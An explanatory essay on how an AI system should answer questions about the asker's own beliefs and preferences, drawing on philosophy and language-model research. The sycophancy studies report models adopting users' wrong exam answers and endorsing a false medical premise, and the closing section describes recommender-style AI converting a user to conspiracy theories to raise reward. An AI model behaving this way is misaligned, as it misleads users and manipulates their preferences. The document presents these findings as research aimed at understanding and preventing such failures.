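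She cannot believe this proposition while it is true, though she could perhaps believe it while it is false. In *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, Raleigh gives the example of someone who unconsciously believes something and wrongly thinks that she does not. He therefore defines a "true-belief blindspot" for a given person as a proposition that can be true, but not while that person believes it.

In the case of error, believing the conjunction again requires B(*u*), but the conjunction is true only if B(not-*u*) also holds. The woman could believe the conjunction and be right, but only by holding contradictory beliefs about the drug, which would be irrational.

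Blindspots of ignorance cause trouble for the idealized-judge standard before anyone answers a question. The standard requires the informed judge to have learned everything relevant that the system knows. The system knows that the drug is harmful and that the woman does not believe it, but nobody can learn both of these things about their own case while both remain true. The judge can learn only that the drug is harmful and that she *used* not to believe it. Taken literally, the standard therefore sets a condition she cannot meet, and stating it properly requires the advisor reading's change of tense.

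A proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 extends the point from one person's beliefs to everybody's knowledge. If somebody knew that "*u* is true and nobody knows it", they would know *u*, which would make the second half false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so nobody can know the whole statement. So if there are any unknown truths, there are also truths that nobody could know. Fitch got the proof from an anonymous 1945 referee's report, and archival research later identified the referee as Alonzo Church.

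### Answers that survive being believed

The simplest fix is to say what time the answer refers to: "When you asked, you believed that the drug was safe, and you were wrong." The woman can believe this without making it false. This is enough for most purposes.

A vaguer answer can also stay true after she believes it. Suppose she takes five medicines and the system tells her only that she is wrong about the safety of one of them. She can accept this, much as an author can say in a preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. But the answer stays true because it leaves her error uncorrected. A developer who rewarded answers for staying true once the asker believed them would therefore favor the vague warning over the useful one.

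A related dispute about what people ought to believe suggests a better aim. In 2007 Bykvist and Hattiangadi used blindspots to attack the idea that, when someone considers a proposition, they ought to believe it if and only if it is true. For a true blindspot, this would oblige the person to do something impossible. Raleigh replies that the norm should instead be that one ought *not* to believe a proposition if and only if it is false. It is always possible to refrain from believing a falsehood. Similarly, an AI system could not get the asker to believe every true answer in its original wording, but it could try to avoid leaving her with false beliefs. It would then use the dated version of "You are mistaken", because the present-tense version would leave her with a false belief.

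Once the woman believes that the drug is harmful, she has no reason to change her mind again. The medieval philosopher John Buridan found a sentence about which she could hold no such stable opinion: "You do not believe this sentence." If she believes it, it is false, and if she does not, it is true. An outsider who knew her opinion could work out whether the sentence was true, but she could not do the same, because whichever opinion she settled on would be wrong.

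Some philosophers doubt that it is always irrational to assert one of Moore's sentences. *Just Another Article on Moore's Paradox, but We Don't Believe That* defends cases in which it is rational, using the dual-process theory of the mind, on which fast automatic thinking runs alongside slow deliberate thinking. The trial records might convince the woman that the tablets are harmful, yet she might keep reaching for them as though they were safe. She could then reasonably say, "It is harmful, but apparently I still believe it is safe," judging her belief from her behavior as an observer would. If habits like this count as beliefs, some present-tense answers stay true even after she is informed. It is not obvious that they do count, and "part of me still acts as if it were safe" may describe her better.

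### When asking makes up her mind

So far the woman has had an opinion before she asked. Suppose instead that she has taken the tablets for years without wondering whether they are safe. When she asks herself "Do I believe it is safe?", she will probably think about the drug rather than search her mind for a stored opinion. Her doctor prescribed it and it is sold everywhere, so she answers yes. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of deliberation. In the formulation Raleigh takes from Shah and Velleman, deliberating about whether to believe something just is deliberating about whether it is true.

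In this case, asking the question produced the belief it asks about. The asker had no view before she asked, and a minute later she had one. The advisor reading still works if we specify which time the question is about. "You had no opinion until you asked" may be a better answer than yes or no.

Crispin Wright, whose provisional biconditional came up in connection with the chameleon, has a view on which the problem goes deeper. Suppose the woman asks, "Do I intend to stop taking the drug if my next blood test is bad?" On Wright's view, what she sincerely says in reply helps to determine what she intends. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) set out his starting point roughly as follows:

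S intends to do A if and only if (if S is attentive, understands what an intention is and is not self-deceived, then S believes that she intends to do A).

Without an independent account of self-deception, the condition about self-deception amounts to "and S is not wrong about her intentions", which makes the definition trivial. Wright therefore drops the condition. He accepts that the shorter equation is sometimes false, because people do deceive themselves, but claims that in any particular case we are entitled to accept it unless we have reason not to. He explains this entitlement by arguing that people's opinions about their intentions partly determine what those intentions are.

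Wright's *Self-Knowledge* (2000) discusses a broader version that covers beliefs and hopes as well as intentions. He finds it in Wittgenstein and calls it the "Default View". On this view, we must defer to what a person is willing to say about her own mind unless we can make better sense of her by overruling her.

If this is right, the *uninformed* asker has authority over the question about stopping. The informed judge knows about the kidney damage and would presumably intend to stop at once, but that has no bearing on what the asker intends. An advisor would have to find out what the asker would sincerely have said, and correct that answer only if her conduct made little sense otherwise, for instance if she said she would stop and then ordered another year's supply.

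The view also bears on how far an AI with good data about someone can overrule them. Wright imagines a secret agent under torture who gives no outward sign of pain, while his torturers read the pain off their instruments. On one theory, "I am in pain" is an expression of pain, like a wince, and people have no special knowledge of their own minds. Wright objects that this would absurdly leave the agent knowing less about his own pain than his torturers do. A system that tracks what the woman buys and reads is a little like the torturers. Its data may count for more on what she intends than on whether she is in pain, and the Default View allows for that.

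Paul Boghossian objects that Wright's account presupposes what it tries to explain. It uses a person's judgments to fix the facts about her mental states, but a judgment is itself a mental state with a content. It must already be a judgment *that she intends to stop* before it can settle anything. According to the lecture notes, the objection is clearest for belief, because the definition uses "S believes that", and it is less clear why it should extend to intention. So Wright's view seems weakest for questions about belief, such as "Do I believe the drug is safe?" A defender can reply that self-ascriptions only *partly* settle such facts, but then needs to say what settles the rest.

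*Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* (2008) gives another reason for caution, arguing that Wright's defence would equally show that an object's shape depends on people's judgments, which Wright wants to deny. Wright himself worries that, without further support, the Default View comes to little more than a "take-it-or-leave-it recommendation". *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) reports Christopher Peacocke's argument that there is an alternative to the Default View for anyone who denies that people either perceive or infer their own mental states. The more modest point about transparency, that people sometimes make up their minds because someone asks them a question, holds whatever the right account of self-knowledge turns out to be.

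### "Is there miasma here?"

The woman and her informed self both know what it means for a drug to be safe. Other questions use a concept that the informed judge would have abandoned. People once blamed epidemics on miasma, a foul vapour that rotting matter supposedly gave off. Someone who holds this theory might walk into a room where several people have flu and ask, "Is there miasma here?"

Learning about viruses does not change the air in the room, so the information does not change the fact. The difficulty is that the informed judge would no longer ask the question. If pressed, she would probably say no, because miasma does not exist, and she would say the same about every room, however many people had fallen ill in it. The advisor reading does not help, because she is already talking about the asker's room.

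An AI that thinks in terms of viruses may have no variable for miasma. Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables in their theorems and leave open what an honest answer would mean in such a case.

Christiano and colleagues sketch an answer using two examples of illness at a party. In the first, ten guests fall ill, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such clusters of illness. The researchers think the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes such clusters and "miasma" is the humans' word for it. In the second, a bioterrorist gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it. People might blame miasma here too, but the AI should say that there was none, because the poisoner reproduced the usual pattern only by coincidence.

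A human simulator could answer yes about both parties, and a strict informed judge would answer no about both. The sketch gives yes for the infection and no for the poisoning. This keeps a distinction that matters to the asker, because a newcomer could catch the flu from the guests at one party but not at the other.

However, a "yes" leaves her theory uncorrected and may even seem to confirm it. She might burn incense to drive off the vapour and then share a cup with someone who is ill. But a bare "no" might persuade her that the room was harmless, which is worse. Christiano and colleagues do not require the AI to explain germs. Still, "There is no such vapour, but something here could make you ill" would serve her better than either one-word answer, and she could understand it without learning any biology.

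They also concede that the boundaries are fuzzy, and regard the right behaviour in such cases as a problem more for philosophy than for machine learning. Suppose all the sick guests have gone home and the virus survives only on a door handle. The cause of the clusters is still in the room, but it is not in the air, where miasma is supposed to be. The asker's concept of miasma is too imprecise to settle whether the room still contains any.

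## Language models asked what a user believes

The woman who takes tablets for joint pain left the AI system to work out what she believed about them. Researchers have tested language models on an easier version of her question, in which the user states a belief and then immediately asks what that belief is. Many models still answer incorrectly when the belief is false.

The main test comes from Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*. Their benchmark, KaBLE (short for Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In some tasks the model judges whether a statement is true, and in others it says what somebody believes or knows. The task that matters most here has 1,000 items, half of them about true statements and half about false ones, all in the same form:

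"I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"

The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so.

The journal version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For older models the figure was 38.6 per cent. When the believer was someone else ("Mary believes that p"), falsity lowered accuracy by only 1.6 per cent in the newer models and 15.5 per cent in the older ones. The newer models also correctly judged about 91 per cent of both true and false statements. The most recent models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7, date from early 2025, so these scores are out of date.

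A model that answers "no" gives the answer the user would give after learning that p is false, so the error matches the idealized-judge standard without the advisor reading. But Suzgun and colleagues tested ordinary language models that nobody had trained to imitate an informed judge, so the match needs another explanation.

### Ten models and eighteen verbs

The most useful follow-up is by Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They gave the same 1,000 statements to ten models with downloadable weights, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "am certain" and "seriously doubt". They also tried adding an instruction that the model's job was not to check facts but to answer the question about the user's stated belief. The results for "believe" varied widely between models:

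| Model | Correct on true beliefs | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on false beliefs, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

The Qwen 3.5 models are from 2026, and two of the three do far worse than Llama 3.3, which is from 2024, so the problem did not simply go away as models improved. It is not universal, since Gemma 3 27B hardly has it. The last model in the table has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, which may be why it does worse than the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models, so these scores are little evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

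The last column rules out the simplest explanation, that the models cannot represent a false belief. Adding one sentence took Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B from 33 to 96 per cent. Nguyen and Salim also moved "yes" to second and third place, and the gap between true and false beliefs remained in every model, which rules out a preference for whichever option came first.

### Correcting the user, or misreading the question

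Nguyen and Salim's explanation is "task confusion", meaning that the model answers whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. They used another language model to sort 9,000 chains of reasoning by their main strategy. In about 43 per cent, the main strategy was to check the facts. When the user's claim was false, these chains led to the right answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. In one example, the user "supposes" that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true," corrected the pope and the religion, and answered no.

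That could come from a habit of correcting errors, which developers have good reason to encourage. It could also happen because the prompt is odd. People rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a listener may assume they meant a more sensible question, such as "Am I right to believe this?"

Redundancy alone does not explain the results, because the newer models in the KaBLE study did well on "Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p?", which is just as redundant. Still, a question about Mary might be a reading exercise. People normally know their own beliefs without asking, so a listener has more reason to reinterpret the first-person version.

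Nguyen and Salim tried three instructions, which forbade, permitted or required fact-checking. All three described the question as being about "the user's stated belief", so each should have raised accuracy if the only problem was that the models misinterpreted the question. Averaged over four verbs of positive belief, accuracy on false claims was 48.3 per cent with no instruction, 80.7 when the instruction forbade fact-checking, 56.8 when it permitted it and 37.2 when it required it. Checking whether a claim is true therefore seems to influence a model's answer about what the user believes, even when the prompt says the question is about belief. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an instruction to check a fact can reasonably be read as a request to report the result.

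A better test would be a question that cannot mean "Am I right?" James Zou, one of the KaBLE researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks, "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?" The answer has to be a number, but Zou says the model instead asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. This suggests that the model tends to correct users, but it is a single example from an interview, and Zou does not say how often it happens.

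The other verbs show more about which question the models answer in place of the user's. Suppose the user says, "I seriously doubt that p," and asks whether they doubt it. A model that merely answered "Is p true?" would be right when p was true and wrong when p was false, just as with "believe". But the models did worse when p was true (54.4 per cent right) than when it was false (69.1 per cent). They would show this pattern if they were judging whether the user's *attitude* was correct, since it is a mistake to doubt a truth. An informed asker would also give these answers, because she would no longer doubt what she had learned was true. Some of the errors may simply be confusion over the negative wording.

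Statements of partial confidence help distinguish these two accounts. An informed user would be certain either way, so a model answering on her behalf would deny that she was "40% confident" of a claim. But the five largest models accepted such statements at least 73% of the time, and usually more than 90%, for every stated level from 0 to 80%. Accuracy on false claims fell only at 100%, by between 18 and 48 points. The models therefore do not generally treat the user as someone who knows what the models know. They object when the user is certain of something false, which looks much more like checking whether the user's claim is correct.

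One of the largest gaps Nguyen and Salim found is harder to interpret. For "I vaguely remember that p", accuracy was 50 points lower on false claims than on true ones. In ordinary English, nobody remembers something that never happened, so a model that answers no may be using the word "remember" correctly. This objection does not apply to "am certain", where the gap was 49 points.

Nguyen and Salim also measured attention inside the models. In nine of the ten, attention to the false claim was significantly higher on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. Weakening this attention raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The intervention did little or nothing for the other models, so the causal evidence is limited to one small model.

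Correcting the user is often the right thing to do. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, wants a system to register the speaker's state of mind first and then check the fact if appropriate. The best answer for the woman with the tablets would do both, as in "Yes, you believe it is safe, and it isn't." KaBLE's three options don't allow that answer. An instruction that forbids fact-checking would improve the score but could prevent the model from warning her, and Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that people could use it to suppress legitimate corrections.

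### When the user's belief replaces the fact

Language models also make the opposite mistake, giving the user's belief when asked for the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions and added a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong, but on average the models chose it 63.7 per cent of the time. Some of the models were weak to begin with, but even the one that chose the user's answer least often did so well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. Changing "I believe" to "They believe" reduced the effect in every model.

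In KaBLE, models asked what a user believes wrongly answer with the facts. Here they make the opposite error and answer a question about the facts with what the user believes. Both errors are worse when the belief is stated in the first person. Encouraging one error is not a good way to correct the other, because a model that simply deferred to users would do very well on the KaBLE question "Do I believe that p?" but would also tell the woman that her tablets were safe.

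### Beliefs that a model has to infer

Research on stories is more favourable, and shows that a model's knowledge need not affect its account of what someone else believes. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look for it there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, repeated a 2007 experiment on this bias and found none in GPT-5, which gave a probability of almost 100 per cent to the answer that fitted the character's belief. GPT-4o did less well.

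Researchers partly understand how a model does this. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using pairs of stories in which a character either sees an object move or misses it. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They copied the output of one head at a time from one story into the other and measured how far the answer shifted. Heads in the middle layers tracked whether the character's belief differed from reality. Heads in later layers then retrieved the old location or the new one.

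Largely the same middle-layer heads mattered when the stories involved an out-of-date photograph, and when the prompt was computer code in which one variable kept an old value, so these heads are not specific to minds. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. A signal extracted from the photograph prompts changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one extracted from the belief prompts. Transfer in some other directions was much weaker. On photograph prompts, for example, the signal from code had only 23 per cent of the photograph signal's effect.

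Sahin and colleagues, then, found a mechanism for marking that a record no longer matches the world. A user's false belief about the First Crusade differs because it never matched the world. The user is also part of the conversation, whereas *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) points out that earlier work on these mechanisms relied on third-person stories.

The stories also supply the evidence about who saw what, which models may struggle to extract. In household scenarios from *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 93.1 per cent of the facts about the world but only 33.8 per cent of the facts about who had access to them. Supplying the access information raised its accuracy about beliefs only from 49.3 to 60.2 per cent. With the same information, a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 62.8 to 91.4 per cent, so its main difficulty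 was working out what each person could have known.

A model may have no record of what a real user has seen, and then it has to guess. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind a message. Human raters picked the best of GPT-4o's three guesses for each message and rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average, but most of the guesses were about what the user wanted, such as reassurance. The researchers also had models score how likely the user was to be right. In one message, from a collection of questions that rest on false beliefs about cancer, a user whose husband had early-stage rectal cancer asked how soon they could travel after his colostomy. Gemini gave her the maximum score of 1.0 for being right and called her premise completely reasonable. A system that assumes she is right will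 miss the mistake it would need to report if she asked, "Am I mistaken about anything?"

### What a perfect score would leave open

A program that always printed "yes" would get all of KaBLE's "Do I believe that p?" items right. Nguyen and Salim guarded against this in their attention experiment by also asking the model whether each claim was true, but even a model that does well on both tasks could be following any of several standards. On "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", with p false, the direct translator says yes because the user does believe it, and the advisor reading gives the same answer. The human simulator also says yes, because anyone who had read the user's first sentence would conclude that she believed p. Only an informed judge answering about her own beliefs would say no.

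A model can also reach the right verdict about beliefs without considering anyone's beliefs. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on Moore's sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Like people, the models generally rated these as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions. They accepted such a sentence much more readily when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. That is the right reaction, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit the speaker to believing it.

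Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker in various states of mind could say, and separately what state of mind a speaker must be in to say each sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models answered that a speaker who had evidence of rain but believed it was dry could say only that it was not raining. Yet when given the Moorean sentence, they answered that this same speaker might have said it. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning traces. They had apparently learned a rule about a famous kind of sentence, and a model could learn KaBLE's format in the same way.

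To distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, testers would need a different question, such as "Am I mistaken about p?", on a subject where the graders of the model's training answers shared the user's mistake. The translator would answer yes and the simulator no. The testers would have to know more about that subject than the graders did.

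## "What do I want?": questions about the asker's preferences

Anyone who answers a question about preferences has more to decide than someone who answers a question of fact. If a woman is wrong about the safety of her tablets, the trial records show which belief she should give up, but no record shows in the same way which of her wishes she should give up. "What do I want?" can also mean at least three different things.

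A man who has just started keeping bees owns two books on bee diseases, a thick old encyclopedia and a short modern handbook. He asks an AI system, "Which of these do I want to read?" He has been looking forward to the encyclopedia all week. The system has information showing that many of the encyclopedia's remedies no longer work, and that the handbook would teach him what he needs in a few evenings. His informed self already knows both books by heart, so he doesn't want to read either.

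| What he might be asking | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do I prefer now? | The encyclopedia |
| What would I prefer to read if I were informed? | Neither |
| What would it be good for me to prefer? | The handbook |

The idealized-judge standard gives the answer "neither" if the informed judge reports his own preferences. This is another case of the conditional fallacy, because learning what is in the books removes the wish to find out.

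For questions about belief, the advisor reading fixed this by having the judge speak about the actual asker. Here the judge can do that and still give two different answers. He can report that the man wants the encyclopedia, or he can say that he would like the man to want the handbook. A system that answers only "the encyclopedia" lets the man waste his winter, but answering only "the handbook" tells him something false about his own mind if he meant the question literally. A sensible reply covers both: "You've been wanting to read the encyclopedia, but the handbook would help you more."

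A system can learn what the asker prefers now from evidence about them, just as it would learn what they believe. It is harder to learn what would be good for them to prefer, and philosophers of well-being have worked for decades on an answer that appeals to an informed judge.

### What he would want himself to want

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how accounts of what is good for a person developed. On the simplest account, something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This fails for someone who wants to take a strong drug but doesn't know its long-term effects. The obvious correction is that something is good for me if and only if I *would* desire it with full information about it and its consequences.

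Philosophers then added that I should know about all the other lives open to me, be able to understand what I know, have experienced those lives, and reason well about how to get what I want. Each condition makes my informed self a better judge, but also less like me. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self's desire to work on hard problems has little to do with what would make the laborer's life go well.

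The beekeeper's difficulty arises here too. In *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Robertson (2003) quotes the philosopher David Sobel's observation that a fully informed self would never want more information for itself, although getting information is sometimes good for the rest of us.

Peter Railton's solution, in a 1986 essay, was that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. The beekeeper's informed self doesn't want to read the handbook, but he wants the uninformed beekeeper to want to read it.

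Michael Smith drew a similar distinction for reasons to act. *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) describes it as a choice between two models. On the *example model*, you have reason to do what you would be motivated to do if you were rational. On the *advice model*, which Smith thought was obviously better, you have reason to do what you would advise yourself to do if you were rational.

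Johnson thinks the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms. Both it and Smith's advice model are meant to express internalism, the requirement that a person's reasons have some connection to what could motivate that person. Johnson argues that insofar as Smith's model ties reasons to advice, it does not express that requirement at all. The beekeeper might hear that his informed self recommends the handbook and not care. The recommendation still answers his question if he wanted to know what would be good for him. But if he was asking what *he* wants, he can reasonably complain that someone else's wishes have replaced his own.

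### Reasons that disappear with ignorance

Robert Johnson pressed the point further in *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999). He argued that a person can obviously have a reason to do something even when the conditions of the test prevent the motivation that the test is meant to detect. Hyun quotes and builds on this argument in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (2015).

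Reasons to find something out are the clearest examples. Robertson describes someone who has a reason to go to the library because he doesn't know something. Sobel calls such a reason *fragile* because the actual person has it but the informed self does not. Sobel's example is a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who has never eaten it has a reason to try it, but his informed self, who knows the taste from experience, does not.

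Robertson suggests in a footnote that the advisor may not need to be *fully* informed. An advisor can send the man to the library after recognizing only that the man lacks information he needs, even if the advisor lacks it too. This is close to Bernard Williams's version of internalism, which Robertson defends against Sobel's objections. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations he already has. Someone who realizes that he doesn't know how to treat his bees can decide in this way to consult a book without first learning what it says.

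This is probably the most practical fix for questions like the beekeeper's, but it gives up the idea that the judge should be fully informed. Someone would have to decide what to withhold, and the right choice depends on the question.

Defenders of these analyses have tried other repairs. Joshua Gert replied to Johnson in *Avoiding the Conditional Fallacy* (2002). In 2014, Kate Manne replaced the informed self with a conversation with an ideal advisor. On her view, which Hyun discusses, a person has a reason to do something only if they would end up at least somewhat motivated to do it after the advisor had reasoned with them.

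The case of a man about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin seems to refute this. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but by the end of a conversation with a fully informed advisor he would already know, so he would have no motive to find out. Manne's answer is to stop the conversation earlier, when the advisor has told him only that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks and has asked whether he would like to know what it does contain. At that point he wants to find out.

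Hyun accepts this reply for the glass of petrol but describes people for whom even the shortest conversation is too long. Ms. Introvert is lonely and would benefit from calling an old friend, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks, so after talking to an ideal advisor she would no longer want to call anyone. Mrs. Prideful is hungry, but she loses all her ordinary desires as soon as she talks to someone far more rational than she is. In both cases, contact with the advisor removes the desire, whatever the advisor says.

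Railton's formula avoids these cases because his advisor only has to form a wish about Ms. Introvert, while an AI system has to talk to her to answer her question. Her case is contrived, but a milder version could occur if a lonely user spends an hour asking a chatbot whether to call a friend and by the end feels less need to call.

### Whether the informed self is still the asker

Norlin (1995) reviews two objections that Connie Rosati raised to full-information theories in 1995. One is that people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, a woman who lacks empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathize with her friends to fully grasp how this feels to them. But the woman may not care what this more empathetic person wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self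 who loves chocolate recommends it.

Rosati was cautious about how much this proves. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that its standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to consult it. She later turned this into a requirement that an idealization counts only if the person, thinking under the best conditions people can normally attain, would care what she would want for herself once idealized. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, calls this a more plausible variant of Williams's position. The beekeeper might accept advice from a version of himself who had studied bees, but reject it from one who had lived every life open to him.

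Rosati complains that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu offers another reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, which counts those ideals among her motivations. The tactless woman may lack empathy but wish she were kinder, and that wish gives her a reason to listen.

Rosati's other objection is that a fully informed self may be impossible. If someone must decide whether to become more sympathetic to other people or stay stubbornly insensitive to them, she would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Anyone able to appreciate both would be so "chameleon-like", as Norlin puts it, that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Sobel also concluded, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994),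 that the approach was unworkable. Shemmer thinks this line of argument succeeds against the usual form of the theory, because experiencing an event from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one.

Norlin says Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a person leads to difficulties, and he proposes limiting "full information" to what the person is capable of knowing. That is enough for choosing a book, but it may not be enough for deciding whether to have a child. Robertson recalls Harry Frankfurt suggesting that raising a child might be the only way to see that it is a valuable experience. Robertson sympathizes with this idea but believes it is, strictly speaking, false.

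### An advisor made of software

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers whether such objections also apply to "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The AI would use the informed self's wishes to find out what is good for someone, without assuming that those wishes *make* it good.

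A long comment under the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, explains the basic method. The AI models how a person makes decisions, separates the person's values from their beliefs, and replaces the beliefs with its own knowledge. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water, in the adjusted model he chooses water.

If we simply apply this substitution to the beekeeper, we get a decision-maker who has no use for either book. But the comment also gives the adjusted decision-maker an accurate model of the original person, so it can predict how *he* would react. This makes it much more like Railton's advisor. The comment adds this model to answer Sobel's worry that an informed self, used to a far better existence, might think its ordinary counterpart better off dead. An advisor that could predict the ordinary person's reactions would see that many modest improvements would delight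 him.

The commenter also rejects the idea that the advisor should adopt the desires of every life it considers. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't regard this as a reason to give him any. He would prefer to judge the possible lives by his present values. That keeps the decision away from the addict, but people who expect to grow wiser may not want to give their present values that authority.

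Shemmer raises a more basic difficulty. The advisor needs some standard for turning its own desires into advice. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but that shows only what would suit John. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he perversely wanted his actual self to suffer. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer considers requirements that avoid this circularity, such as that the advisor must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual self has reason to trust. He argues that the resulting theory no longer fits ordinary intuitions about well-being.

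The circularity matters less to a developer than to a philosopher, because a developer can use a standard that presupposes some idea of what is good for people. But the developer then has to supply that idea and also choose an idealization. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, including access to all relevant information, vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts, and a long process of reflection or negotiation between different perspectives. These could lead to different advice.

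### Preferences that depend on what happens next

Sometimes an advisor has no stable preference to consult. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone considering marriage who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. More information will not help, since she already knows how her preferences will change. Bykvist argues that a theory risks incoherence if it uses a person's preferences to determine which of two things is better for her, and her desires to determine which things are good for her.

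An AI system can add to the problem by changing the asker's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. The usual model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′.

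Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action may score high under the person's original θ and low under their new one. They call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no way of acting is best under R_θ for every θ the person could reach.

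In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate being shown them at first and scores it −100, but once the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores it +100. If the developer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, the total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. Under this scoring, the best policy for any plan longer than two steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time implicitly use this scoring method.

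Scoring everything by Bob's *initial* preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he loses interest.

Judging by a person's initial preferences can also favor changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that judges by that ambition should encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition.

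Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count:

| Rule | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Favors converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favors converting Bob even in a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in bad preferences, or make Derek miserable |
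| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, one step ahead | Can still favor clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
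| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may change the person's preferences to others |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule allows the AI to influence someone only if each of their possible selves would consider the result no worse than if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. Under this rule, the AI can do nothing for Bob because his two possible selves disagree so completely.

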